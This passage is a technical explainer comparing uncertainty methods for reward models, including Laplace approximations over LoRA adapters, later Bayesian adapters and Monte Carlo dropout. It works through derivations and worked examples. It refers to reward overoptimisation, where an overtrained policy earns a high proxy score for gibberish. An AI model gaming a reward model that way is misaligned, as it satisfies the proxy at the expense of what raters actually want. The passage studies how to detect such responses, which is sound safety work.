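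Training a reward model can make the backbone lose such information. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages embeddings that separate preferred responses from rejected ones, but it doesn't encourage them to preserve other differences between responses. If none of the training responses were gibberish, the loss doesn't penalize a backbone for placing gibberish next to fluent prose. A pretrained backbone without fine-tuning may preserve more of these distinctions, since predicting text requires many of them, but its embeddings are less suited to predicting preferences. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a frozen backbone did better when the backbone had already been through reward-model training. The training that helps the head predict preferences may therefore also leave it unable to detect some unfamiliar responses.

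Spectral normalisation, the other half of Xu and colleagues' method, should counteract this by limiting how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. A transformer layer adds its output $f(h)$ to its input $h$, giving $h + f(h)$. If $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L < 1$, two inputs remain at least $(1-L)$ times as far apart as before, so the layer cannot merge them. But Xu and colleagues normalise only the linear output layer in each transformer block. The attention mechanism and the other transformations can still stretch distances, so nothing guarantees that $L$ is below 1 for the whole block. Even with that guarantee, the network would only preserve the distances between the vectors that enter the first layer, and those distances reflect which words a text contains more than whether it makes sense.

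A fixed backbone also hides uncertainty of its own. In the work described above, "fixed" often means fixed after training. Cercola and colleagues describe their backbone as frozen, yet they trained the last two layers of the model, about 6 million parameters or 16% of the total, on the same comparisons as the head. Other settings of those parameters would presumably have fitted the comparisons about as well and produced different embeddings. Writing $\omega$ for the backbone's weights, the full predictive variance is

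$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb E_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}[r\mid\omega]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big[\mathbb E[r\mid\omega]\big].$$

A Bayesian last layer estimates the first term from a single $\omega$ and omits the second. If two plausible backbones place the same gibberish differently, one near good answers and the other far from them, only the second term captures the disagreement. To include it, the posterior has to cover at least some of the weights that produce the embedding.

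## A Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model through a few million extra weights spread across its layers. A posterior over these weights can include some of the uncertainty about the embedding, which a Bayesian last layer omits. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that a layer with input $u$ computes

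$$h = W_0u + \Delta W\,u, \qquad \Delta W = BA.$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which puts a Gaussian posterior on the adapters and treats the frozen weights as known. They used it on Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, with adapters that had about 6 million. A covariance matrix over all 7 billion weights is impossible to store. One over the adapters alone would take up 72 terabytes at four bytes for each distinct entry, which is still far too much, but further approximations can shrink it to about the size of the adapters.

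### From training comparisons to a covariance

Laplace-LoRA leaves ordinary training unchanged. Developers train the adapters on the comparisons and take the result as the MAP weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, where $\theta$ now contains every entry of every $A$ and $B$. Then they need the curvature of the loss. Let $g_i^+$ and $g_i^-$ be the gradients, with respect to $\theta$, of the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$, and let $d_i = g_i^+ - g_i^-$. The exact curvature of that comparison's loss is

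$$p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top - (1-p_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta\,(r_i^+ - r_i^-).$$

For a linear head the second term is zero. For adapters it isn't, and it can make the total curvature negative in some directions, which no Gaussian can represent. The usual remedy is to drop it. What remains is the *Gauss–Newton* matrix

$$F = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top,$$

which for the Bradley–Terry loss equals the *Fisher information* that Yang and colleagues use. The posterior covariance is $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$, with $\lambda$ the prior precision as before.

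$F$ is too large to store, so Laplace-LoRA treats each $A$ and each $B$ as a separate layer and ignores the covariances between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary over the training data and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary. For an $A$ of 8 by 4,096, the full block would have about 1.07 billion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 16.8 million and 64.

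The larger factor is still as big as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues keep only its leading directions, ten in the configuration they describe, which take 40,960 numbers to store. They add each new training vector to the current set, compute a singular value decomposition and keep the top ten directions, so they never hold the full factor in memory. A simpler option is to keep only the diagonal of $F$, but in their experiments this did not consistently improve calibration.

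The prior precision can come from the training set alone. Yang and colleagues maximise the *evidence*, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. With $P$ adapter weights, the Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda) \approx \log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \log p(\theta_{\text{MAP}}\mid\lambda) + \tfrac P2\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\log|\Sigma|.$$

They take 100 gradient steps on $\lambda$ with everything else fixed. Alternatively, they hold out 20% of the data and choose the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions of the held-out labels.

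The last step turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a score. Near the MAP weights,

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y) + g^\top(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of this response's score with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so the predictive variance is

$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top\Sigma\,g.$$

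If only the head is uncertain, $g$ is the embedding $z$, and this is the formula for the Bayesian last layer. Otherwise each scored response needs its own gradient, which takes more compute.

For one adapter matrix, write the kept part of the large factor as $UU^\top$, the small factor as $LL^\top$, and the gradient as a matrix $G$. The layer's share of the variance is then

$$\Lambda_\ell = \frac{\|G\|^2}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,v^\top M^{-1}v, \qquad v = \mathrm{vec}(U^\top G L),\quad M = I + \tfrac1\lambda\,(L^\top L)\otimes(U^\top U).$$

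The first term is the variance under the prior alone, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. With rank 8 and ten kept directions, $M$ is only 80 by 80.

### Why the prediction uses a linearised network

The smallest possible adapter has one weight in each matrix. Let the score be $b\,a\,x$, with both MAP weights equal to 1. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that the comparisons contribute a curvature of 19 to each weight. If the covariance between $a$ and $b$ is ignored, as in Laplace-LoRA, each weight has a variance of $1/20 = 0.05$. The gradient is $(x, x)$, so the linearised variance is $0.05x^2 + 0.05x^2 = 0.1x^2$. Exact sampling of the two weights gives

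$$\mathrm{Var}[ba]\,x^2 = (1.05^2 - 1)\,x^2 = 0.1025x^2.$$

The extra 0.0025 comes from the product of the two deviations, which linearisation drops. On these numbers the choice hardly matters.

It matters a great deal once the covariance is included. The comparisons only determine the product $ba$, so the full curvature is

$$F = 19\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $b$ slightly and lowering $a$ by the same amount leaves the product almost unchanged, so the data add no curvature in that direction and the variance there stays at the prior value of 1. In the direction where both weights rise together, the variance is $1/39$. The linearised variance of the score is now $0.051x^2$. Sampling weights from the same Gaussian without linearising gives an average score of $0.51x$, about half the MAP score, and a variance of $0.55x^2$, nearly eleven times the linearised variance. The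 draw $b=2$, $a=0$ makes every score zero, although it is only 1.4 standard deviations from the centre.

This happens because the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised model. It describes which small weight changes leave the scores unchanged, but the sampled weights differ from the MAP weights by much more than that. Predicting with the linearised model as well keeps the predictions consistent with the curvature, leaves the average score at its MAP value and adds no sampling noise. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier papers that found linearised prediction more effective than sampling weights, but their own comparison covers only ways of converting the linearised Gaussian into class probabilities.

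### When two responses share an embedding

The gradient $g$ can differ between responses that have the same embedding, so this posterior may avoid some cases of feature collapse. As an example, we can extend the small adapter to two inputs, $x_1$ for business vocabulary and $x_2$ for repetition. We keep $b=1$ and set $A = (a_1, a_2) = (1, 0)$, so the trained adapter gives repetition no weight. The adapter's output $b(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$ is the embedding, and the head returns it unchanged as the score.

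A decent answer with inputs $(1,0)$ and a repetitive one with inputs $(1,5)$ both get the embedding 1, so any Bayesian last layer must assign them the same variance. Their gradients with respect to $(b, a_1, a_2)$ differ, however, at $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,5)$. If no training response was repetitive, $a_2$ keeps its prior variance of 1. If the other two weights each have a variance of 0.05, the predictive variances are 0.1 for the decent answer and 25.1 for the repetitive one, or standard deviations of 0.3 and 5.0. The proxy would give the repetitive answer the same score as before, but with much larger uncertainty.

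There are limits to what an adapter can reveal in this way. To first order, a small change to the adapter alters the layer's weights by

$$\delta(BA) = (\delta B)\,A + B\,(\delta A).$$

The first part depends on the input only through the $r$ combinations that $A$ already computes, and the second changes the output only along the $r$ directions that $B$ already uses. Linking an unused input feature to an unused output direction requires changing both $A$ and $B$, so the linearised variance omits it. If the frozen layers map two responses to the same representation before any adapter receives them, uncertainty in the adapter cannot separate them.

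The comparisons may not determine $W_0$ well for predicting preferences, even if pretraining on a great deal of text determined it well for predicting words. Fully fine-tuned reward models might fit the same pairs equally well but disagree about gibberish. The adapter posterior includes only the part of that disagreement that a small change of $A$ and $B$ can reproduce.

### Applying it to reward models

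Yang, Robeyns and another set of colleagues applied the method to reward models in a 2024 paper, the source of the "ensure quality and quality" response. They trained rank-8 adapters on their small proxy and fitted the posterior afterwards. This required little new theory because the Bradley–Terry model treats each comparison as a two-class classification problem with the two scores as logits, which provides the likelihood needed for the curvature calculation. The result is a Gaussian for each score, $\mathcal N(r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y), \Lambda(x,y))$.

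The curvature of a comparison depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, so an implementation that computes the Kronecker factors by treating the responses as separate inputs loses the terms that link them. The matrix $M$ of Zhang, Ton and colleagues has the same fault. In the earlier two-feature example, losing these terms would lower the variance of the weight on length from 1 to about 0.005. Yang and colleagues do not specify how their factors combine the two responses.

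They consider two penalised scores:

$$\tilde r = r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}} - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde r = r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}} - k\Lambda.$$

The first is a lower percentile of the score's distribution, about the 16th when $k = 1$ and the 5th when $k = 1.64$. The second is the certain score that a risk-averse chooser with exponential utility would accept in place of the uncertain one, where $k$ is half the coefficient of risk aversion. For the same $k$, the variance penalty is larger only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 30. Thirty standard deviations below the mean is not a meaningful percentile, so a $k$ that large is only a tuning parameter.

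The overtrained policy's gibberish response scored 7.1. Suppose an ordinary answer scored 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $k=1$, the first penalty would put the gibberish below the ordinary answer if the gibberish's standard deviation were above 4.6, and the second would do so if it were above 2.1. Yang and colleagues do not report $\Lambda$ for this response. They tested the penalties by checking whether they improved the gold score of responses selected by best-of-$n$ sampling.

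Both penalties use the variance of a single score. For choosing among responses to one prompt, the variance of the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response would be better, as with a linear head. This variance is $(g-g')^\top\Sigma(g-g')$, which uses the same gradients.

### How training and prior affect the variance

The value of $\lambda$ matters even more for adapters than for a linear head, because the comparisons may leave millions of adapter weights unconstrained. In the repetition example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation of the gibberish from 5.0 to 0.16 and that of the decent answer from 0.3 to 0.04. The gibberish still has the larger standard deviation, but at $k=1$ its penalty falls from decisive to negligible. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a value of 1,000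 for a Laplace approximation over an entire reward model.

Neither way of choosing $\lambda$ solves this problem. Held-out comparisons usually resemble the training comparisons, so they rarely test the directions where $\lambda$ matters most. The evidence is highest when $\lambda$ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine, divided by the squared length of $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so that length partly depends on the random starting values of $A$, which are unrelated to human preferences. Yang and colleagues do not report the $\lambda$ they used for reward models or how they chose it.

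The trained weights may not be a MAP estimate. Both Laplace-LoRA papers use zero weight decay, so no prior acts on the weights during training, and $\lambda$ appears only afterwards. Without a penalty, a flexible reward model can keep widening the score gaps on its training pairs. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is only 0.0003 for a gap of 8, so long training can erase most of the curvature. The variance then rises for both familiar and unfamiliar responses, even though the training comparisons have not changed.

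Keeping ten directions per layer has a similar effect. The approximation treats any direction outside those ten as unexplored, even if the training responses varied along it. This matters little if the inputs to a layer lie mostly in a few directions. Otherwise, familiar responses also get variances close to the prior value, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

A Gaussian around one setting of the weights also leaves out every other setting that fits well. Some of these are harmless duplicates, as in the scalar adapter, where $a=b=-1$ gives exactly the same scores as $a=b=1$. But a second training run might end at weights that rank the training pairs equally well and score gibberish quite differently, and $\Lambda$ does not account for that possibility.

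Ensembles can find such alternatives, and Yang and colleagues also fit a Laplace posterior to each of several separately trained reward models. They average the $n$ scores and give the average a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\Lambda_i$. This is correct for the average of independent Gaussians, but it leaves out the disagreement between the models, which is the main thing an ensemble adds. Suppose three models score a response 0, 3 and 6, each with a variance of 1. The formula gives a variance of 1/3. If the three models are equally plausible accounts of the true reward, the variance is 7, of which 6 comes from their disagreement. Averaging the scores may still help, but the combined penalty doesn't include this disagreement.

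### Calibration outside reward modelling

Most of the evidence about Laplace-LoRA comes from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In the original experiments on Llama2-7B, Yang and colleagues compared a posterior over all the adapters with one over the output-layer adapter alone. They measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On Winogrande-small, a commonsense task with 640 training examples, the error was 31.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 24.7% with an ensemble of three models, 22.8% with the output-layer posterior and 2.1% with the full posterior. This suggests that much of the useful uncertainty was outside the last layer.

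*Temperature scaling*, a cruder method that divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, did almost as well on some measures. When Yang and colleagues set aside part of the training data for tuning, temperature scaling cut the calibration error on Winogrande-small to 12.8%, against 7.8% for the full posterior, and the average log loss was 0.68, against 0.66. Temperature scaling lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, so much of the improvement in calibration is not evidence that $\Lambda$ is larger where the model is wrong.

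Their tests on unfamiliar subjects bear more directly on that, and the results are mixed. They fine-tuned the model on elementary science questions, then tested it on professional and academic ones. On law questions, where accuracy was about 37%, the full posterior reduced the calibration error from 35.2% to 24.7% when they chose $\lambda$ using the evidence, but the model was still badly overconfident. When they chose $\lambda$ using held-out data instead, the output-layer posterior had a lower calibration error than the full one in all four subjects, with 15.7% against 23.9% on law. The two were closer on log loss, and each did better in some subjects. These results suggest that covering more weights doesn't reliably produce better warnings far from the training data.

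In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested Laplace-LoRA and several newer methods on Qwen3 models. They found that Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent across datasets and needed far more memory for prediction than the other methods. When they repeatedly chose ten new examples to label and retrained, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA's curvature estimate is poor when the training set is very small.

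Bayesian methods helped most when data were scarce. On Winogrande with an 8-billion-parameter model, all the methods converged to similar performance as the training set grew. A reward model may learn from tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so little of that benefit may remain on ordinary responses. The benefit may last on overoptimised responses, since extra training data of the usual kind may not include anything like them. The closest test of this added heavy noise to medical images. Laplace-LoRA and three newer Bayesian methods were much less certain of their wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning was, but temperature scaling again did about as well.

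### Later Bayesian adapters

The newer methods differ mainly in which weights are random and how much those weights vary. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and variance for each entry of $A$ during training, while $B$ has no uncertainty. Training maximises the same kind of lower bound as a variational last layer. In the repetition example, the weight $a_2$ would in principle keep its prior variance, because no comparison gives a reason to change it. At prediction time, *BLoB* samples adapters, usually ten, and runs the whole network for each.

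ScalaBL, an earlier method by Samplawski and colleagues, makes only $r$ numbers per layer random. It computes $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, where the random vector $s$, of length $r$, rescales the adapter's components. It needs very few extra parameters and did especially well when they used it to choose new examples to label. In the repetition example, however, it would give the decent and the repetitive answer the same variance, because rescaling the adapter's one component can't bring in an input that the component ignores.

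Like Laplace-LoRA, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a finished adapter. It adds Gaussian noise of a single overall size and uses a binary search to find the most noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. This avoids computing curvature, but the noise then doesn't depend on which directions the training comparisons covered. With a noise variance of 0.05 on both entries of $A$, the repetitive answer with inputs $(1,5)$ would get a variance of 1.3. An answer with inputs $(5,0)$ would get 1.25, even if raters had compared thousands of responses that differed in business vocabulary. Under Laplace-LoRA, the corresponding variances are 25.1 and 2.5.

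Two methods allow more complicated distributions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) places a sparse Gaussian-process prior on both $A$ and $B$, summarised by a small matrix for each, and uses a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation, so that the posterior doesn't have to be Gaussian. *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise that depends on the input and is proportional to the size of each weight. Its average prediction equals that of an ordinary adapter, so computing only the average takes no extra computation. But a weight of zero gets no noise, so the unused weight on repetition would count as certain. The repetitive answer would be flagged as uncertain only if the input-dependent part of the noise happened to rise for it.

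*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Langevin sampling, which doesn't assume a fixed shape for the posterior. This method adds noise to gradient steps so that the weights keep moving through the plausible region instead of settling at one point. With enough steps it could in principle reach several modes, but scoring a response then requires a separate evaluation with each sampled adapter.

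Laplace-LoRA appears to be the only one of these methods with a published test on reward models, and that test used a proxy with 70 million parameters. *RewardUQ* cites the 2024 paper as its one example of a Laplace approximation over a reward model's adapters, but its own experiments apply the Laplace method only to a linear head. The tasks in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* are all questions with known answers.

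A recent Bayesian reward model uses no posterior over weights at all. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, show the model $N$ example comparisons along with each new pair. The network outputs a preference probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\tau$, which together define a Beta distribution over the true preference probability. A large $\tau$ means a narrow distribution. They prove that, for a uniform prior and a penalty weight of $\lambda_0/N$, their training loss for a single pair is lowest at

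$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda_0}.$$

This optimum depends on the number of examples and the penalty, and is the same for every pair of responses. With $\lambda_0 = 1$ and 16 examples, $\tau^*$ is 18 whether the question is familiar or gibberish. A trained network may not reach the optimum everywhere, but the loss does not train it to be less confident about responses unlike its training data.

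## Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that sets the output of each unit in a network to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, at each training step. It usually also divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$ to keep the average the same. Dropout discourages overfitting because no unit can rely on any other being present. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, scores the same response several times with different units missing, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. This method needs no curvature matrix and works on any reward model trained with dropout. It is less clear whether the spread depends on what the model learned from the comparisons.

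### Dropout as variational inference

The Bayesian justification comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that read from it. A network with random units missing is therefore a network with random weights, and each weight matrix has the form

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1,\dots,s_d), \qquad s_j = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases}$$

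where $M$ contains the trained values. Call the resulting distribution over weights $q$. Variational inference makes $q$ resemble the posterior by minimising

$$-\int q(W)\log p(\mathcal D\mid W)\,dW + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

Drawing one random mask for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and that estimate is the dropout training loss. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$, the second term is approximately $\frac{(1-p)\lambda}{2}\|M\|^2$, which is weight decay. So training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits $q$ to a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani identify the underlying model as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer's output is the next layer's input.

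The argument has several premises that reward models often violate. Dropout has to come before every weight layer. The weight decay has to match the prior. For a loss averaged over $N$ comparisons, the weight-decay coefficient should be $(1-p)\lambda/(2N)$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. *RewardUQ* trains its dropout model with no weight decay, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. In the second term, the divergence between a distribution on isolated values and a continuous prior is infinite, so the approximation makes sense only if each isolated value stands for a very narrow Gaussian.

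Even when all of this holds, training only searches for a good approximation to the posterior among distributions of this one shape, and none of them may be close to it.

In the original experiments, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two methods designed for Bayesian networks on ten standard regression datasets. Dropout gave the held-out data the highest probability on all ten. They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them far beyond the end of the record. The networks predicted a nonsensical value there, but the spread across masks was wide, indicating high uncertainty.

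### From random masks to a standard deviation

To score a response, draw $K$ random masks, run the model once with each, and collect the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The score and its uncertainty are

$$\bar r = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance across dropout masks to account for measurement noise. A Bradley–Terry score has no such noise, so the variance across masks is enough to estimate its uncertainty.

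They used 1,000 masks to draw their plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. *RewardUQ* uses 20. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the estimate of $u$ has a relative error of about 24% with 10 masks, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100. This error matters for best-of-$n$ sampling with a penalty on $u$, because among thousands of responses some will have a low estimate of $u$ by chance, and the selection will favour them.

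For two responses to the same prompt, it makes sense to score both with the same $K$ masks and take the standard deviation of the $K$ score gaps. Any shift that a mask causes in both scores then cancels in their gap, as shared variation does in the variance of a gap under a Laplace posterior. With separate masks, the random errors in the two scores add up instead.

### The variance of a linear head

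For a linear head with dropout on the embedding, no sampling is necessary. Each entry $z_i$ is multiplied by a random factor $m_i$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{1-p} - 1 = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The masked score is $\sum_i \theta_i m_i z_i$ and the factors are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \theta_i^2 z_i^2.$$

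The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. The comparisons affect it only through the trained weights, and a feature with zero weight adds nothing, however extreme its value.

In the two-feature example, where raters compared responses that differed in concrete examples but never in length, the weights were about $(0.9, 0)$. With $p = 0.1$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is $1/9$. The response $(1,3)$, with one example and 300 words, has a variance of $0.81/9 = 0.09$, or a standard deviation of 0.3. A response with one example and 30,000 words has the same variance. Training with dropout would lower the first weight to about 0.8, which would reduce both standard deviations only slightly, to about 0.27.

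The table compares the dropout spread with the Laplace posterior as the training data change. Each entry is the standard deviation of the gap between two responses' scores, with the same dropout masks used for both. In each extra pair in the last row, the responses differ only in length, by 100 words, and raters split evenly on these pairs.

| Training comparisons | One example against none: Laplace | One example against none: dropout | 600 words against 300: Laplace | 600 words against 300: dropout |
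|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs that differ in examples | 0.22 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10,000 such pairs, same proportions | 0.02 | 0.31 | 3.0 | 0 |
| The 100 pairs plus 100 that differ in length | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0 |

With a hundred times more data, the Laplace uncertainty for the examples feature falls by a factor of ten, while the dropout uncertainty rises slightly because the prior no longer pulls the weight toward zero. For the length feature, dropout gives zero uncertainty whether raters tested the feature and found it irrelevant or never tested it. This follows from the form of $q$, in which each weight is either zero or its trained value divided by $1-p$. A weight that is zero on average must therefore always be zero, so dropout cannot represent a weight that is probably near zero but untested.

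Training can make this worse. If the code draws separate masks for the two responses in a pair, randomly dropping the length feature adds noise to the score gap even though both responses have the same length. The noise raises the average loss unless the weight on length is zero, so training pushes that weight to zero without any evidence from raters.

The result depends on how features are arranged among units, and a real embedding is unlikely to have one unit for length. Suppose the two units instead hold the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The same scoring function then has weights of about $(0.64, 0.64)$. For 600 words against 300, the masks disturb two contributions that would cancel without dropout, and the standard deviation of the gap becomes 0.64 instead of 0. This rotation would not affect a Laplace posterior with the same prior. Dropout may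 therefore give an untested feature some variance, but the amount depends on how the network represents features across its units and does not indicate which features the raters tested.

The formula measures how much a score depends on a few large contributions. The proxy gave the gibberish response a score of 7.1. At $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation of that score would be 2.4 if it came from one unit and 0.04 if it came in equal parts from 4,096 units. Overoptimisation might well push a few features to extreme values, and dropout would then give a useful warning, though for a different reason from the one given in the Bayesian argument.

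### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout doesn't approximate epistemic uncertainty. He argued that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, so it resembles the risk inherent in an outcome more than ignorance about it.

A thought experiment supports him. Suppose a developer collects ten times as many comparisons, with the same pairs and the same proportion of picks. The average loss is still the same function of the weights, so with the same dropout rate and weight decay, training has the same optimum and every response gets the same spread. A posterior, by contrast, would have ten times as much curvature from the data. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, the weight decay does depend on the number of examples, but as the table shows, reducing the weight decay can make the spread larger.

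Defenders of dropout can reply that training in a deep network acts on the spread directly. Let $g_i$ be the score gap for training pair $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the random error that the masks add to it. For small errors, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(g_i+\varepsilon_i)\big] \approx -\log\sigma(g_i) + \tfrac12\,\sigma'(g_i)\,\mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon_i].$$

The last term penalises spread on the training pairs, mostly those whose outcome is uncertain, but nothing penalises spread on responses unlike any in training. A deep network can lower the spread on the training pairs, for instance by copying a feature into four units, which halves the standard deviation of that feature's contribution. The spread can then be smaller on familiar responses than on unfamiliar ones, even though it doesn't measure how many similar examples were in the training data.

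This would fit what Gal and Ghahramani saw. Their networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started training with different spreads but ended with nearly the same spread, presumably because the weights adapted. The activation function also mattered. Far from the data, the spread kept growing in networks with ReLU units, which can output arbitrarily large values, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The training data don't determine this difference, so a wide spread far from the data partly reflects the architecture.

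A more common reply is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. Developers can choose the rate that best predicts held-out labels, and a larger dataset should favour a lower one. *Concrete dropout*, which Gal, Hron and Kendall introduced in 2017, learns the rates by gradient descent along with the weights. Its objective includes a term that favours random masks, but this term matters less as the number of examples grows. The learned rate then falls, which reduces the spread.

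Tuning the dropout rate $p$ addresses the objection about the overall size of the uncertainty. But for a linear head, the rate multiplies every response's variance by the same factor, $p/(1-p)$. With the weights held fixed, changing the rate therefore can't change which responses look most uncertain, and the variance from length stays at zero. In that case, choosing a rate is much like choosing the size of the penalty on uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tried rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on six base models and chose 0.1, the top of the range, for four of them. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the standard deviation of a linear head about 3.3 times as large.

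### Where the masks go

The theory calls for masks throughout the network. If the masks disturb the activations $a_j$ in all layers and their effects are small, the variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j\Big(a_j\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2.$$

This is the linear-head formula with every unit's contribution to the score in place of $\theta_i z_i$. It can separate two responses that have the same embedding if they reach it in different ways, but it can't detect an input that the network ignores. In the earlier example, where the small adapter gave repetition a weight of zero, masking the adapter's inputs at a rate of 0.1 gives both the decent and the repetitive answer a standard deviation of 0.33, whereas the Laplace posterior gave them 0.3 and 5.0.

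Monte Carlo dropout is also hard to apply in practice because many current language models, such as Google's PaLM (2022), were pretrained without dropout. Their developers pass over the data only about once and worry little about overfitting. Such a model has never learned to work with units missing, so switching on dropout in all its layers just for scoring produces a spread that reflects how much the missing units disrupt the model. The variational argument doesn't apply, since the model wasn't trained to minimise the dropout loss. Fine-tuning with dropout helps, but a short run on comparisons may not be enough for billions of pretrained weights to adapt.

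Most work on preferences therefore adds dropout near the output, during fine-tuning. With masks on the last embedding only, the backbone runs once per response and only the head is rerun for each additional mask. The drawback, shared with a Bayesian last layer, is that two responses with the same embedding get the same spread. The spread can still be wide on some unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout only before its last layer, and gradually rotated an image of a 1. At two intermediate angles the network classified the image as a 5, but the spread was extremely wide. Those inputs lay between familiar classes, where the network's average prediction was changing too. An overoptimised response is a harder case because the proxy gives it a clearly high score.

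### Dropout in a policy trained on preferences

Masks can also go into a model that has no reward head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solves for the reward:

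$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives an objective that depends only on the policy's probabilities. The trained policy therefore also serves as an *implicit* reward model. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log probability of a response from −200 to −180, its implicit reward is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, ignoring the $Z(x)$ term.

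*RewardUQ* places dropout directly before the language-modelling head, the layer that converts an embedding into word probabilities. Each mask gives the response a different probability under $\pi_\theta$, while the reference policy has no masks. The uncertainty is therefore $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the response's log probability, which is a sum over its tokens. For one token $t$, the variance of the log probability is approximately

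$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i z_i^2\Big(W_{ti} - \sum_v \pi_v W_{vi}\Big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the embedding at that position, $W$ is the head's weight matrix and $\pi_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the bracket is close to zero and so is the variance. The spread thus partly measures how predictable the text is. Repetitive text is very predictable: after a few rounds of "quality and quality", a language model will usually give the next repetition a probability near 1. Those tokens would add almost nothing to the uncertainty, which is the opposite of what a warning about gibberish requires. The head's weights also come largely from pretraining on text, so their size has even less to do with the comparisons than the weights of a reward head.

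### Dropout in preference learning

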